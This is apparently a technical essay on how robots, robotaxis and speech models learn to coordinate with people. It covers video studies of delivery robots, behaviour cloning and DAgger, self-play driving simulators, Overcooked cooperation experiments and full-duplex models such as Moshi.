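A pedestrian with a shopping bag was walking a few metres behind a delivery robot on a pavement. The distance between them stayed the same for about 12 seconds. Then the robot slowed sharply and drifted left, which closed the gap and put it almost directly in front of the pedestrian, who moved further left to compensate. Next the robot braked so hard that its rear wheels left the ground. The pedestrian stopped too, swinging out an arm for balance, and sidestepped left to get round it. But the robot was already rolling again, and the pedestrian had to switch to the right to overtake it.

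Reeves and colleagues could not fully explain the robot's weaving, although lamp posts or bins may have caused it. The pedestrian behind it had even less information. People are usually easy to follow because their speed and direction are predictable, but the pedestrian had to keep guessing what the robot would do next, and nothing in its movements suggested that it was taking the pedestrian into account.

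Other people in the recordings made room much earlier. Two pedestrians on a narrow pavement saw a robot coming and went into single file before they reached it, then squeezed past a post along the edge of the kerb. Three people walking together on a wide pavement curved round a robot that was heading straight for them. This reversed the usual rule, observed by Ryave and Schenkein, that a lone walker is expected to go round people who are walking together. A person pushing a buggy moved close to the shop fronts to leave space, but the robot kept coming towards the same side, and the person had to stop, puffing out their cheeks in exasperation.

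Reeves and colleagues call this effort *accommodation work*. People fit a machine's movements into what they are doing, so the encounter looks like cooperation even though the people have done most of the adjusting. The robots' braking prevented collisions but often left people with a new problem to solve.

A robot can fail to use the room people make for it, as happened in the airport café. Three people were queuing when a cleaning robot headed for the small gap between the first and second. The man at the front stepped forward and the two women behind him moved back. The robot stopped in front of the opening and wiggled from side to side while all three stared at it. After a second or two, the second person widened the gap further. The robot's steering wheel spun one way and then the other, and the robot turned and went round the queue, where the third person had to get out of its way.

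Trautman and Krause argued that robots should expect people to open gaps. The people in the café did so twice, but to no effect. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Pelikan argues that a robot or car should be able to recognise when people are making space and accelerate quickly to use it. A better robot would not have needed the gap in the café, though, because the people were obviously queuing and there was nothing beyond them except the counter.

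People also accommodate robots through talk. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Playing the Robot's Advocate*, studied 200 encounters with Pepper, a humanoid robot, at a science museum in Paris. In one, a child laughed and the robot said "pardon?", as it was programmed to do whenever it detected a sound but recognised no words. The child protested that she hadn't said anything. Instead of treating the "pardon?" as a speech recognition failure, two bystanders told her that the robot had introduced itself and she should do the same, so she gave her name.

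Staff also do some of this work. At one airport gate, a robot was cleaning without difficulty until a plane's passengers came through. It got stuck behind a luggage trolley and blocked their way, and the cleaning supervisor had to drive it off by hand. The cleaners preferred to use the robots at night, when the gates were quieter.

Brown and colleagues accept that the cleaning robots were in some ways good enough. The robots mostly avoided collisions, the delays were short, the staff considered them a success, and public places can cope with a good deal of disruption. But the researchers argue that small frustrations add up, that the cleaners' supervision is easy to overlook, and that the same behaviour could become a serious obstruction if robots were common. This last point is plausible, especially since two robots that stop for each other have nobody to make room for them, but it can't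 be tested with six hours of video of a few robots.

### What a log of these encounters would contain

Suppose an engineer used positions logged in the café to train a policy that copied the robot. The log would show the robot driving towards a queue, the queue opening and nobody getting hit. Behaviour cloning would treat the approach as a good example. A method that scored outcomes only by collisions might penalise the approach little, because the people in the queue had prevented any. A transcript from the museum would have a similar flaw. It would show a robot saying "pardon?" and a child giving her name, and a model trained on it might learn to say "pardon?" to ask for someone's name.

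Positions alone are also a poor guide to who gave way. An engineer might measure each participant's adjustment as the distance between their actual position and the one the constant-velocity model predicts. By this measure, a robot that stopped when it would otherwise have travelled two metres adjusted by two metres. A pedestrian who swerved half a metre to get round it would appear to have given way less, even though the robot's stop made the swerve necessary.

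These recordings are more useful for learning about the partners, because they show how people respond to machines in ordinary use. But the people had adapted to machines that brake late and restart without warning. The pair who went into single file early seem to have expected that they, not the robot, would have to yield. If the next robot gave way sooner, a model trained on the old log might overestimate how much people would cooperate. Its predictions could also be wrong from the start for anyone who has no room to move, like the person with the buggy.

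An engineer would do better to record who was moving aside before the robot acted, how long each person waited, and any signs of annoyance or confusion. Video preserves much of this, but someone has to label it.

### How far the video evidence goes

All three studies present selected episodes. Brown and colleagues chose the clips that showed distinctive problems most clearly, and they say the robots moved without problems much of the time. Reeves and colleagues likewise found that most people on the street paid the delivery robots no obvious attention. The car videos had already been selected once, because people decide which of their videos to put on YouTube.

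Nobody counted how often a stop led to a stand-off, since the researchers weren't trying to measure that, so the rate could be one encounter in ten or one in a thousand. A single case is enough to show that someone can mistake braking for an invitation, much as Schegloff learned something about all the other telephone calls from one exceptional call. But an engineer would need the rate to decide which fault to fix first.

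The delivery study has other gaps that matter for learning. Reeves and colleagues could not tell whether a pedestrian was meeting a robot for the first time or the hundredth, so their recordings can't show how people's behaviour changes with experience. They also could not tell when a human operator might have taken over a robot remotely.

The studies do not establish that any of these machines learned by imitation. The hard braking looks as if a collision detector triggered it, and a programmer could have written that rule without recordings of people. Late detection, slow planning or a copied policy that had drifted away from its data could also produce the same behaviour. The videos are good evidence that avoiding collisions is not enough for smooth interaction, but they don't show that behaviour cloning caused the failures. A policy cloned from considerate human drivers might well have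 handled some of these encounters better.

### Robotaxis at junctions in 2025 and 2026

The YouTube study is more than three years old, and driverless taxis have changed considerably since. Four-way stops are a demanding test for them. At these crossroads, which are common in the United States, every driver must stop, and cars then go roughly in order of arrival. When two cars arrive together, the drivers have to settle the order between themselves.

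Brown has since filmed driverless cars in the United States. In Stockholm University's article, he describes cars that stop at such a junction and take a very long time to go. Sometimes they then set off at the same time as another car and have to stop again. This is another example of the halting problem. The article doesn't date the filming or name the company, so it may not describe the latest software.

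Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has deliberately made its cars less hesitant. A Waymo that reached a stop sign at the same time as another car used to wait for the other car to go, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Eschaton's *About That Safety Thing* (2025). The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive".

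Some people have noticed an improvement. Human Progress' *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, which quotes the same article, mentions a San Francisco passenger who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos. She used to avoid them for trips downtown, and was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, perhaps better.

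Other observations are harder to interpret. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward at a crosswalk before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Creeping forward can help others predict that a car is about to go, but it can also put pressure on someone who is still in the road. MEXC's *Waymo taxis drive like humans and it's not a good thing* (2025) describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that accelerated alongside another car instead of waiting its turn, a mistake that earlier, more polite Waymos would probably have avoided.

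In EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style Confirmed by Alphabet Unit*, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirms that the company adjusted the cars' programming. He says the change was necessary for expanding the service in San Francisco because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that the cars should use "common sense" while still following traffic laws. He explains why Waymo made the change, but not how. Engineers could have rewritten rules, trained the software on more human driving, trained it in simulation or combined these methods, so the improvement can't be credited to any one way of learning.

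The change also makes Waymo's older recordings less reliable, because other drivers may stop going first once they learn that a Waymo no longer always waits. But Waymo's cars record new responses every day.

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, found 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had. Earlier figures in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* put the reduction at intersections at 96 per cent. These figures are strong evidence against the idea that awkward negotiation makes the cars dangerous at junctions, but they don't measure the negotiation itself. The family at the kerb would not appear in them, because nobody was hurt. A better measure would be how often a car and another road user both start and then both stop, and how long they then take to settle who goes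 first.

Driverless cars still have trouble when a person overrides the usual rules. On 6 November 2026, police were holding back traffic on a California freeway to clear debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a Waymo that edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car eventually moved back into line.

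Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Some cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. As with the family at the kerb, the car had to stop and then wait until the other person had finished.

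Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company is correcting this with a software update. He lists questions such an update must address, including what a car should do if it loses sight of the officer, or if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer.

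## Training with partners who respond

A company with cars already on the road can keep recording how people respond to its latest software, but an engineer with a new robot has to get those responses elsewhere. The robot could practise with live people, simulated people or copies of itself.

### Practising on live people

Using DAgger in a real corridor would soon produce the clashes that are rare in a log. At the rates in the invented corridor example, a hundred live passings would give about 20 clashes, the same number as 2,000 logged passings. The live passings would also show how people respond to this particular robot.

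But each clash involves a person, and DAgger's first policies are usually its worst. The expert could control the robot for some of the steps to spare people, but they would then be responding partly to the expert. People who meet the robot every day may also change between rounds of training. DAgger's no-regret guarantee still holds if they do, because it allows the losses to change in any way from round to round. However, it ensures only that one of the policies did well in its own round, with people as they were at the time.

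The labels are also a problem because someone labelling a recording gets no feedback, like the driver with the disconnected steering wheel. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) warns that such labels may make the robot worse. The expert can also see what the other person did next, which the robot couldn't know when choosing. If the expert writes "step right" because the woman is about to go the other way, the label depends on information that, like the hand wave, is missing from the state.

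*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) adds that people act partly from memory, so an expert may respond differently to the same state. In a wide corridor, for example, passing someone on the left may be as good as passing on the right. If the training data contains both equally often, a network trained to minimise squared distance will learn their average and walk straight at the person.

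DAgger's expert has usually been another program, because relabelling every sample is too much work for a person, according to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025). In the simulated warehouses of *IndustryNav* (2025), for example, the expert is the path-finding algorithm A*. Such an algorithm can work out the next step of a route, but it doesn't normally calculate whether a worker carrying a box expects the robot to wait.

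People find it easier to take over when something goes wrong, as in HG-DAgger, but they react late. *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment* (2018) therefore also records a short period before each takeover. Sirius, a method described in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, removes that period from the data. It makes sense to record the period because the mistake probably happened then, but also to remove it, since the actions are the robot's own and copying them would teach it the mistake.

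### When people cover for the robot

Practice can be safer when people are ready to help the robot recover from its mistakes. Suppose a wrong sidestep sets the robot back five decisions if the other person does nothing, but only one if she walks round it. If everyone helped like this, the recoverability u would fall from 5 to 1, and DAgger's bound on the extra cost, uTε, would fall to a fifth of its size.

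But her detour also takes time. If it takes as long as three of the robot's decisions and the engineer counts that time, u is 4. Because u measures the worst case, a single person who can't move aside, such as someone pushing a buggy, raises it to at least 5 again.

Her help can also hide the robot's mistake from its supervisor. If she steps aside before an HG-DAgger expert sees any danger, the expert adds no correction to the data. The original DAgger is less vulnerable to this because the expert labels every state, including the one in which she moved when the robot should have. HG-DAgger is therefore more likely to miss faults that other people cover up, although experts find it easier to use. An engineer could compensate by recording how often people wait, swerve or start and stop, and by asking them about it.

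There is little direct evidence on this. The real-car test by Kelly and colleagues used simulated obstacles, so it can't show how pedestrians would have coped with the learner's early mistakes.

### Why replaying the log misleads

Simulation spares real people those mistakes. The simplest way to fill a simulated street is log replay, in which everyone else repeats their recorded movements, as in the SCAND playback test.

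*NuPlan* (2021) introduced a widely used benchmark for self-driving cars with three kinds of test. In the open-loop test, a planner only predicts what the human driver did. In the two closed-loop tests, the planner controls the car. The other vehicles replay the log in one of these tests and respond to what happens in the other.

The responding vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Their acceleration is:

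dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its target speed, a its maximum acceleration, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* its target gap. The exponent δ is usually 4. On an empty road at half the target speed, the vehicle accelerates at 15/16 of its maximum. When the gap shrinks to s*, the last term reaches 1 and the vehicle stops accelerating. These simulated drivers react to whatever is ahead of them, but they stay in the centre of their lane, and the benchmark's pedestrians still follow their recorded paths.

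Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared several planners on 1,118 of the benchmark's 15-second scenes. All scores run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Predicting the human driver | Driving in replayed traffic | Driving in IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver, learned from logs | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN, learned from logs | 64 | 73 | 72 |
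| PDM-Open, learned from logs | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM, a rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, an extension of IDM | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's own recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The best predictor, PDM-Open, is a small network that receives only the car's own recent movement and the centre line of its route. It predicted the human driver better than networks that also had information about other road users. When it controlled the car, however, its small errors built up and it could leave the road. The rule-based IDM planner drove much better than PDM-Open, even though it predicted the human driver poorly.

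The copycat problem appears here too. Dauner and colleagues added two seconds of the car's past movement to the inputs of a version of PDM-Open that did not use the centre line. Its prediction score rose from 69 to 72, but its driving score in IDM traffic fell from 51 to 38.

The last row is the most relevant to interaction. The simulated car tries to follow the path that the human driver took, and it scores 94 when the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. It falls short of 100 partly because the simulator's steering sometimes drifts off the path. When the other vehicles follow IDM instead, the score drops to 80. The intended path is the same in both tests, so the change in traffic must account for the drop. The human driver chose that path in response to the recorded vehicles, and it suits the IDM vehicles less well. A real driver would have adjusted to the new traffic, so the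 lower score reflects a weakness of replaying a fixed recording rather than a weakness of human driving.

Replay can make a planner look worse than it is. *NuPlan* cites an earlier finding that most interventions in such simulations were needed because the traffic didn't react, for example when a replayed vehicle drove into the car under test. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) examined all 15 of their driving policy's collisions in the benchmark's 1,118 scenes. In four, a replayed pedestrian walked into the policy's car, which had stopped or was trying to get out of the way.

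Replay can also make a planner look better than it is. If another driver made room for the human in the recording, the same gap opens at the same time for the planner, even if the planner approached in a way that would have made that driver close it. Replayed drivers are also never confused by a planner that hesitates for too long, so replay cannot reproduce the problems that this hesitation causes.

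Dauner and colleagues call replayed traffic excessively aggressive and IDM traffic unrealistically passive. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that testing against IDM traffic may also favour planners that resemble IDM. The IDM planner scored about the same in both kinds of traffic, so these results show little sign of a large advantage. PDM-Closed had a different advantage because it chooses among possible plans with a scoring rule that closely resembles the benchmark's own.

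### Simulated people learned from logs

Models learned from recordings might behave more like people than a formula does. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge tests how well such models reproduce the behaviour in Waymo's driving logs. Its realism score covers features such as speed and the distances people keep from one another.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues tested SMART, a leading model of this kind, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). SMART predicts each road user's next small movement much as a language model predicts the next word. It was trained in two stages on 52 days of human driving. The first stage was ordinary supervised learning, in which the model always starts from recorded situations. The second was closed-loop fine-tuning, in which it acts in simulation and learns to stay close to the recorded behaviour.

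The second stage addresses covariate shift by training the model in situations that the model's own errors produce, but it adds no new information about people. If a simulated pedestrian meets a car that behaves unlike any in the log, fine-tuning still pulls her behaviour towards what a logged pedestrian did in front of an ordinary driver.

SMART had the highest realism score in the comparison, 0.755, but in scenes where it controlled every road user, 6.1 per cent of them had a collision. A model can thus reproduce the usual speeds and distances and still make mistakes that people rarely make, as the pedestrian predictors did when they predicted that people would walk through each other.

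Training a robot with simulated people is circular when their behaviour was itself learned from logs. If the logs contain few clashes, the simulated people have few examples of how to resolve one. The robot will learn to deal with whatever they do in a clash. It would then do well in tests with simulated people from the same source, even if real people behave differently.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) cloned human players from recorded games of a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The clones sometimes got stuck repeating an action, such as walking into each other, so the researchers had to add a rule that made a stuck clone take a random action. Other agents then practised with clones that recovered by following this rule, rather than by copying anything people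 had been observed doing.

Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in two, training one clone on the first half as a practice partner and another on the second half for testing. This sensible precaution can expose an agent that has merely learned the quirks of one clone, but not errors that both clones share, such as getting stuck. *BCR-DRL* (2024) is among the later papers that reused clones from that project for testing, so its Overcooked results measure coordination with clones.

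### Learning to cook with a copy or a crowd

In self-play, a policy practises with copies of itself, so the engineer doesn't need a model of people. The partner also improves as the learner does. This has produced superhuman players of games such as chess and Go.

Cooperation is harder because there may be several equally good ways to do it. Suppose two copies of a robot meet in a corridor and each steps to its own right with probability p, and otherwise to its left. They get past each other if both choose right or both choose left, so their chance of success is:

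p² + (1 − p)²

This is lowest at p = ½. Training pushes p towards 1 if it starts slightly above ½, and towards 0 if it starts slightly below. Either way, the copies end up passing each other perfectly. But if they settle on the left and then meet people who step right 90 per cent of the time, they will pass them smoothly only one time in ten.

Carroll and colleagues explain why competitive games don't expose this weakness. In their competitive example, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the agent expects 8 points with a perfect partner, but both get only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

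They tested the idea with five kitchens. The two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks easily get in each other's way, and in one of them neither cook can finish a soup alone. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen. They then compared three ways of producing a partner for a human cook:

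1. Agents that had practised only with themselves or with other agents.
2. Clones of human players.
3. Agents that had learned by reinforcement learning with a cloned human as their partner.

Agents trained through self-play did extremely well with copies of themselves but struggled to match plain cloning when paired with the test clone. Agents that had trained with a different cloned human did better than both, but still fell short of what an agent could achieve by training with the test clone itself.

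Trials with real people showed the same pattern less strongly. In most kitchens, the agents that had practised with a clone scored higher with people than the self-play agents, and in some the difference was statistically significant. The clone predicted these people much less accurately than it predicted the test clone, but practising with it still helped, so an inaccurate simulated person can be a useful practice partner. The circularity is a more serious problem for testing, where the simulated person has to stand in for a real one.

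Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, asked whether varied artificial partners could replace the human recordings. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play. Each starts from different random settings, so they can settle on different conventions, such as always passing on the left or always on the right. The researchers also keep two earlier versions of each agent, one from the start of training and one from when it had reached half its final score. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all 96 partners, which no longer change, so it has to adapt to them.

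The unskilled partners were very important, because an agent that has worked only with experts may be unable to work with a beginner. When paired with a partner cloned from human play, an agent trained with them delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for one trained only with the finished partners. With partners that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

The researchers then recruited 114 people online, who played with agents from every training method and said which of their last two partners they preferred. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored significantly higher with people than agents trained by self-play or with cloned humans, and people preferred them. This is good evidence that training with varied partners can help more than training with a human model built from a small log. The cloned humans came from only five recorded games per kitchen,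 half of them set aside for testing, so training with a better human model might have worked better.

A varied set of practice partners can still lack preferences that people have. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a player dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignores this and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. All its practice partners had been trying to maximise the score, so none of them had such a preference. The paper's remedy is to add partners with different preferences, including preferences that lower the score.

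*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method that trains an agent on a deliberately varied set of conventions. In one kitchen, CoMeDi was the only method tested that averaged higher with people than the 3.25 people averaged with an expert human, though the evidence for this is modest (p = 0.045). About 47 per cent of 5,000 sampled situations from these games clearly matched one of the trained conventions. People's behaviour in the rest was less distinctive, so CoMeDi may have benefited as much from encountering many situations during training as from learning the right convention.

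### A driving policy that never saw a human driver

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used self-play to train a driving policy without any recordings of human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. In less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors, the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving.

One network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, but the researchers varied their size and the weight each gave to avoiding collisions, comfort and obeying red lights. They also made some drivers occasionally fail to notice other vehicles, and others brake for no reason. Each road user could see the others' positions and speeds, but had to infer from their movements where they were going and how cautious they were, as real pedestrians do.

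The policy learned to take turns merging from two lanes into one, to drive through crowded roundabouts and to turn across oncoming traffic without a traffic light. It beat the best specialised planners on three benchmarks without further training. In 44,097 scenes based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In long simulations with copies of itself, all set to be careful, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

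This is strong evidence that a machine can learn to negotiate with other road users without copying anyone. During training, the policy encountered situations that human logs would rarely contain, and it practised recovering from its own mistakes and those of erratic partners.

The tests don't show how the policy would drive among people who respond to it. In the scenes from Waymo's recordings, the other cars followed paths that people had driven, but variants of IDM set their speed. The figure of 3 million kilometres can't be compared directly with human crash rates either, because the other cars were all driven by careful copies of the same policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues emphasise that all their work took place in simulation.

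The policy did less well at behaving like a human than at staying safe. It scored 0.62 for realism in the sim-agents challenge, which was better than several models trained on human data but well below the 0.755 that Cornelisse and colleagues later measured for SMART.

### Which conventions self-play can discover

Gigaflow's reward encouraged the policy to follow the direction marked on the map for each lane and penalised it for crossing a stop line at a red light, so the policy didn't discover these conventions by itself. The reward had no term for merging in turn, but self-play can produce it because it helps everyone reach their destination without a collision.

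Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen tested this difference directly in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). They trained a policy in a similar way on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. In 128 test scenes, the car started in the wrong lane for its next turn. It moved to the correct lane in time in all but one scene, though it often did so only one to three seconds before a left turn.

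The policy had not learned who has priority at a junction. In each of 63 scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a give-way line. The researchers positioned the cars so that they would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59 per cent of the time. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene.

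The two cars coordinated perfectly by a rule of their own, which each could rely on the other to follow because the same policy controlled both. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first, so a car using this policy might pull out in front of someone who did not plan to slow down.

This result may not generalise far. Sisask and colleagues deliberately set no penalty for crossing the line, because a car in Tartu has to stop there only if someone is coming. Their networks were also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and this network trained for the equivalent of 57 years, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Gigaflow's policy rarely ignored stop signs in the CARLA driving simulator, but the Gigaflow paper is inconsistent about whether its reward covered them. It's therefore unclear whether the policy learned to stop on its own or because it was penalised for not stopping.

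Pedestrians had even less influence on the policy from Tartu. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths during training, so they never waited to see what a car would do. When a pedestrian stood at a crossing, the car stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenes. When a pedestrian was already walking across, the car passed in front 15 per cent of the time, stopped 14 per cent of the time, and passed behind the other 71 per cent. Passing behind avoids a collision just as well as stopping, but it may feel very different to the pedestrian, and one who hesitated halfway could end up in the car's path.

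The policy also drove as if other drivers would cooperate more than they did. In some CARLA scenes, it pulled out to overtake while another vehicle was coming the other way. Both braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the blockage. The policy had trained with copies of itself, which may have been better at resolving such blockages than the simulator's traffic.

Self-play can also fail to learn a convention because the simulator lacks the signal involved. These simulators leave out the wave a driver uses to let someone cross. Even if they included it, two copies of an agent could just as easily learn that a wave means "stop". Carroll and colleagues mention agents that taught themselves the card game Hanabi and came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

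*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies for up to 100 billion steps and tested them both with copies of themselves and in IDM traffic. It concludes that longer training alone could not close the gap between the two settings, and recommends varying the reward, as Gigaflow did. This variety prepares a policy for more kinds of partner, but the policy still doesn't learn which kind is normal in a particular place, such as Tartu.

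### Adding a little human data

A small log may be enough to supply that information. Cornelisse and colleagues cloned a policy from 30 minutes of human driving, then used it as an anchor during self-play. Their reward was very simple, with a point for reaching the destination and a point lost for a collision or leaving the road. Training minimised:

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ E[D_KL(τ(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | s))]

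The first term is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. In the second, τ is the cloned anchor, π_θ is the learner, and D_KL measures how much their action probabilities differ. E averages this difference over the situations the learner itself reaches, and λ sets its weight in the loss.

This partly resembles DAgger, because training repeatedly compares the learner's choices with another policy's in situations the learner has created. The anchor is a poor expert, since it was trained on only half an hour of driving and may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. But the reward encourages the learner to depart from the anchor's bad choices, and the final policies drove much better than their anchors.

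| Training method | Human driving used | Collisions it caused among replayed road users | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1 per cent | 0.680 |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7 per cent | 0.725 |
| SMART with closed-loop fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6 per cent | 0.755 |

The anchor slowed the car, which took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for self-play alone. The car also kept a greater distance from the vehicle in front. Only 2 per cent of the collisions it caused changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, compared with 23 per cent for self-play alone.

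Half an hour is about 200 of the dataset's nine-second scenes. If each scene contained one encounter and one encounter in a hundred went wrong, the anchor's data would include about two such failures. The anchor can show the learner how fast people usually drive and how much room they leave, but it provides little information about how they get out of a stand-off. The learner has to learn that by training with copies of itself.

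Cornelisse and colleagues tested their policies only in simulation, with replayed road users, IDM traffic and copies of the policies themselves, and leave open how well the results would transfer to real roads. On the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the rate of collisions caused by the anchored policies rose to 2.1 to 2.8 per cent. The replay test also rewards skill at avoiding road users who don't respond. Policies trained directly against replays did best on that test, causing collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes, but did worse than the anchored policies when they met copies of themselves.

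Other groups disagree about how closely self-play should follow human data. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and keeps its policies close to a large model trained on logs. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that imitation losses hold a policy near the logged behaviour and so limit what self-play can explore. The right balance probably depends on the behaviour, since an engineer would want a car to follow local habits about who goes first but not to copy local drivers' mistakes.

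*SHRED* (2026) uses no logged trajectories and gives pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving, rewards and goals. In Gigaflow, a pedestrian was in effect a very small vehicle that steered like all the others. Because SHRED's pedestrians learn alongside the cars, they can respond to them, unlike those in Tartu. The designers still have to decide what pedestrians want, and a reward for crossing safely does not account for annoyance at a car that stops too close.

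*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving policy to a new city through self-play on a map of that city, without recording anyone there. The map can include an unfamiliar kind of roundabout, but it doesn't show whether drivers in that city usually let others in.

An engineer could combine these sources, for example by using self-play to practise recovery, a small log to choose among conventions, and supervised trials with people to find errors in the simulation. The table shows what each contributes.

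| Source of responses | Which failure it addresses | What it costs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live people | The learner's own errors and people's changed responses | People have to put up with a poor policy, and an expert has to label or intervene | People cover for the robot's faults, and regular partners change their habits |
| Log replay | The learner's own errors, in part | Little beyond the log and a simulator | Nobody responds to the robot |
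| Rule-based traffic | The learner's own errors, and any responses that the rules include | Somebody has to write the rules | The simulated drivers are too passive and too alike |
| Simulated people learned from logs | The learner's own errors, and responses similar to those in the log | A large log and closed-loop fine-tuning | Training and testing can share the same mistakes about people |
| Self-play with varied partners | The learner's own errors, and many possible responses | A vast amount of simulated practice and a carefully designed reward | The policy may settle on conventions that people don't share |
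| Self-play with a human anchor | The same, with a pull towards common human habits | Simulated practice and a small log | The log may lack rare human responses and people's reactions to machines |

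## Recorded conversation as a test at large scale

The half-hour of driving that anchored Cornelisse and colleagues' policy may have contained only a couple of encounters that went wrong. By contrast, 2,000 hours of telephone calls would contain about 90,000 repairs at the rate Levinson reports. If learning from logs fails mainly because they hold too few examples of trouble and recovery, machines that learn from recorded conversation should do well.

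### Learning to listen while speaking

Older voice assistants are *half-duplex*, which means that they either listen or speak. A small separate program guesses when the user has finished, often from a silence, and only then does the language model start its reply. A *full-duplex* model listens and speaks at the same time. *D2* (2026) describes both kinds in the same terms. If Xᵢ is the user's audio in the i-th stretch of a conversation and Yᵢ is what the model produces in response, training fits these probabilities:

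P(Y₁, …, Y_N | X₁, …, X_N) = Πᵢ P(Yᵢ | X₁, …, Xᵢ, Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

Each Xᵢ is a complete turn for a half-duplex model and a short chunk of fixed length for a full-duplex model. The full-duplex model may speak or stay silent during each chunk, so it has to learn when to speak as well as what to say.

*Moshi* (2024) introduced the first full-duplex language model for live conversation, built by Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris. Moshi works in steps of 80 milliseconds and keeps its own speech and the user's in separate streams. It has no built-in notion of a turn, so it can train on conversations with any amount of overlap. Kyutai gives the amounts of audio in each collection:

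| Training stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Speech in general | Mostly English audio on a single track | 7 million hours |
| Simulated pairs | The same collection, split by software into one speaker and everyone else | Drawn from the 7 million hours |
| Real pairs | Fisher, a set of telephone calls with a track for each caller | 2,000 hours |
| Acting as an assistant | Scripted dialogues in synthetic voices | 20,000 hours |

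Moshi could learn how two people time their speech around each other only from the telephone calls, because the simulated pairs contained no overlap and left the inactive speaker perfectly silent.

Training on these calls is behaviour cloning, with one caller as the expert and the other as the partner. The state is what both have said so far, and the action is the expert's next 80 milliseconds of sound or silence. A five-minute call contains 3,750 such actions for each caller.

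Few of those actions switch between speaking and silence. The median turn that Levinson and Torreira measured would last about 15 steps, so a model that always kept speaking if it was speaking, and stayed silent if it was silent, would choose correctly between the two more than nine times in ten. But it would never start a turn, which is another instance of the copycat problem.

The last stage used no recorded conversations between a person and an assistant. *Moshi* reports that the researchers had a language model write dialogues instead, sometimes with the instruction "Use a lot of backchanneling" (brief encouragements such as "mhm"). They also scripted exchanges in which Moshi asks the user to repeat or clarify a garbled question. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes a later system, partly descended from Moshi, whose speaking component also trains on synthesised dialogue.

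Real two-track recordings are scarce. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) calls them "the binding constraint", because they require two speakers, separate channels, precise timing and care over privacy. *DialogueSidon* (2026) attributes the gap between speech models and human conversation partly to this shortage.

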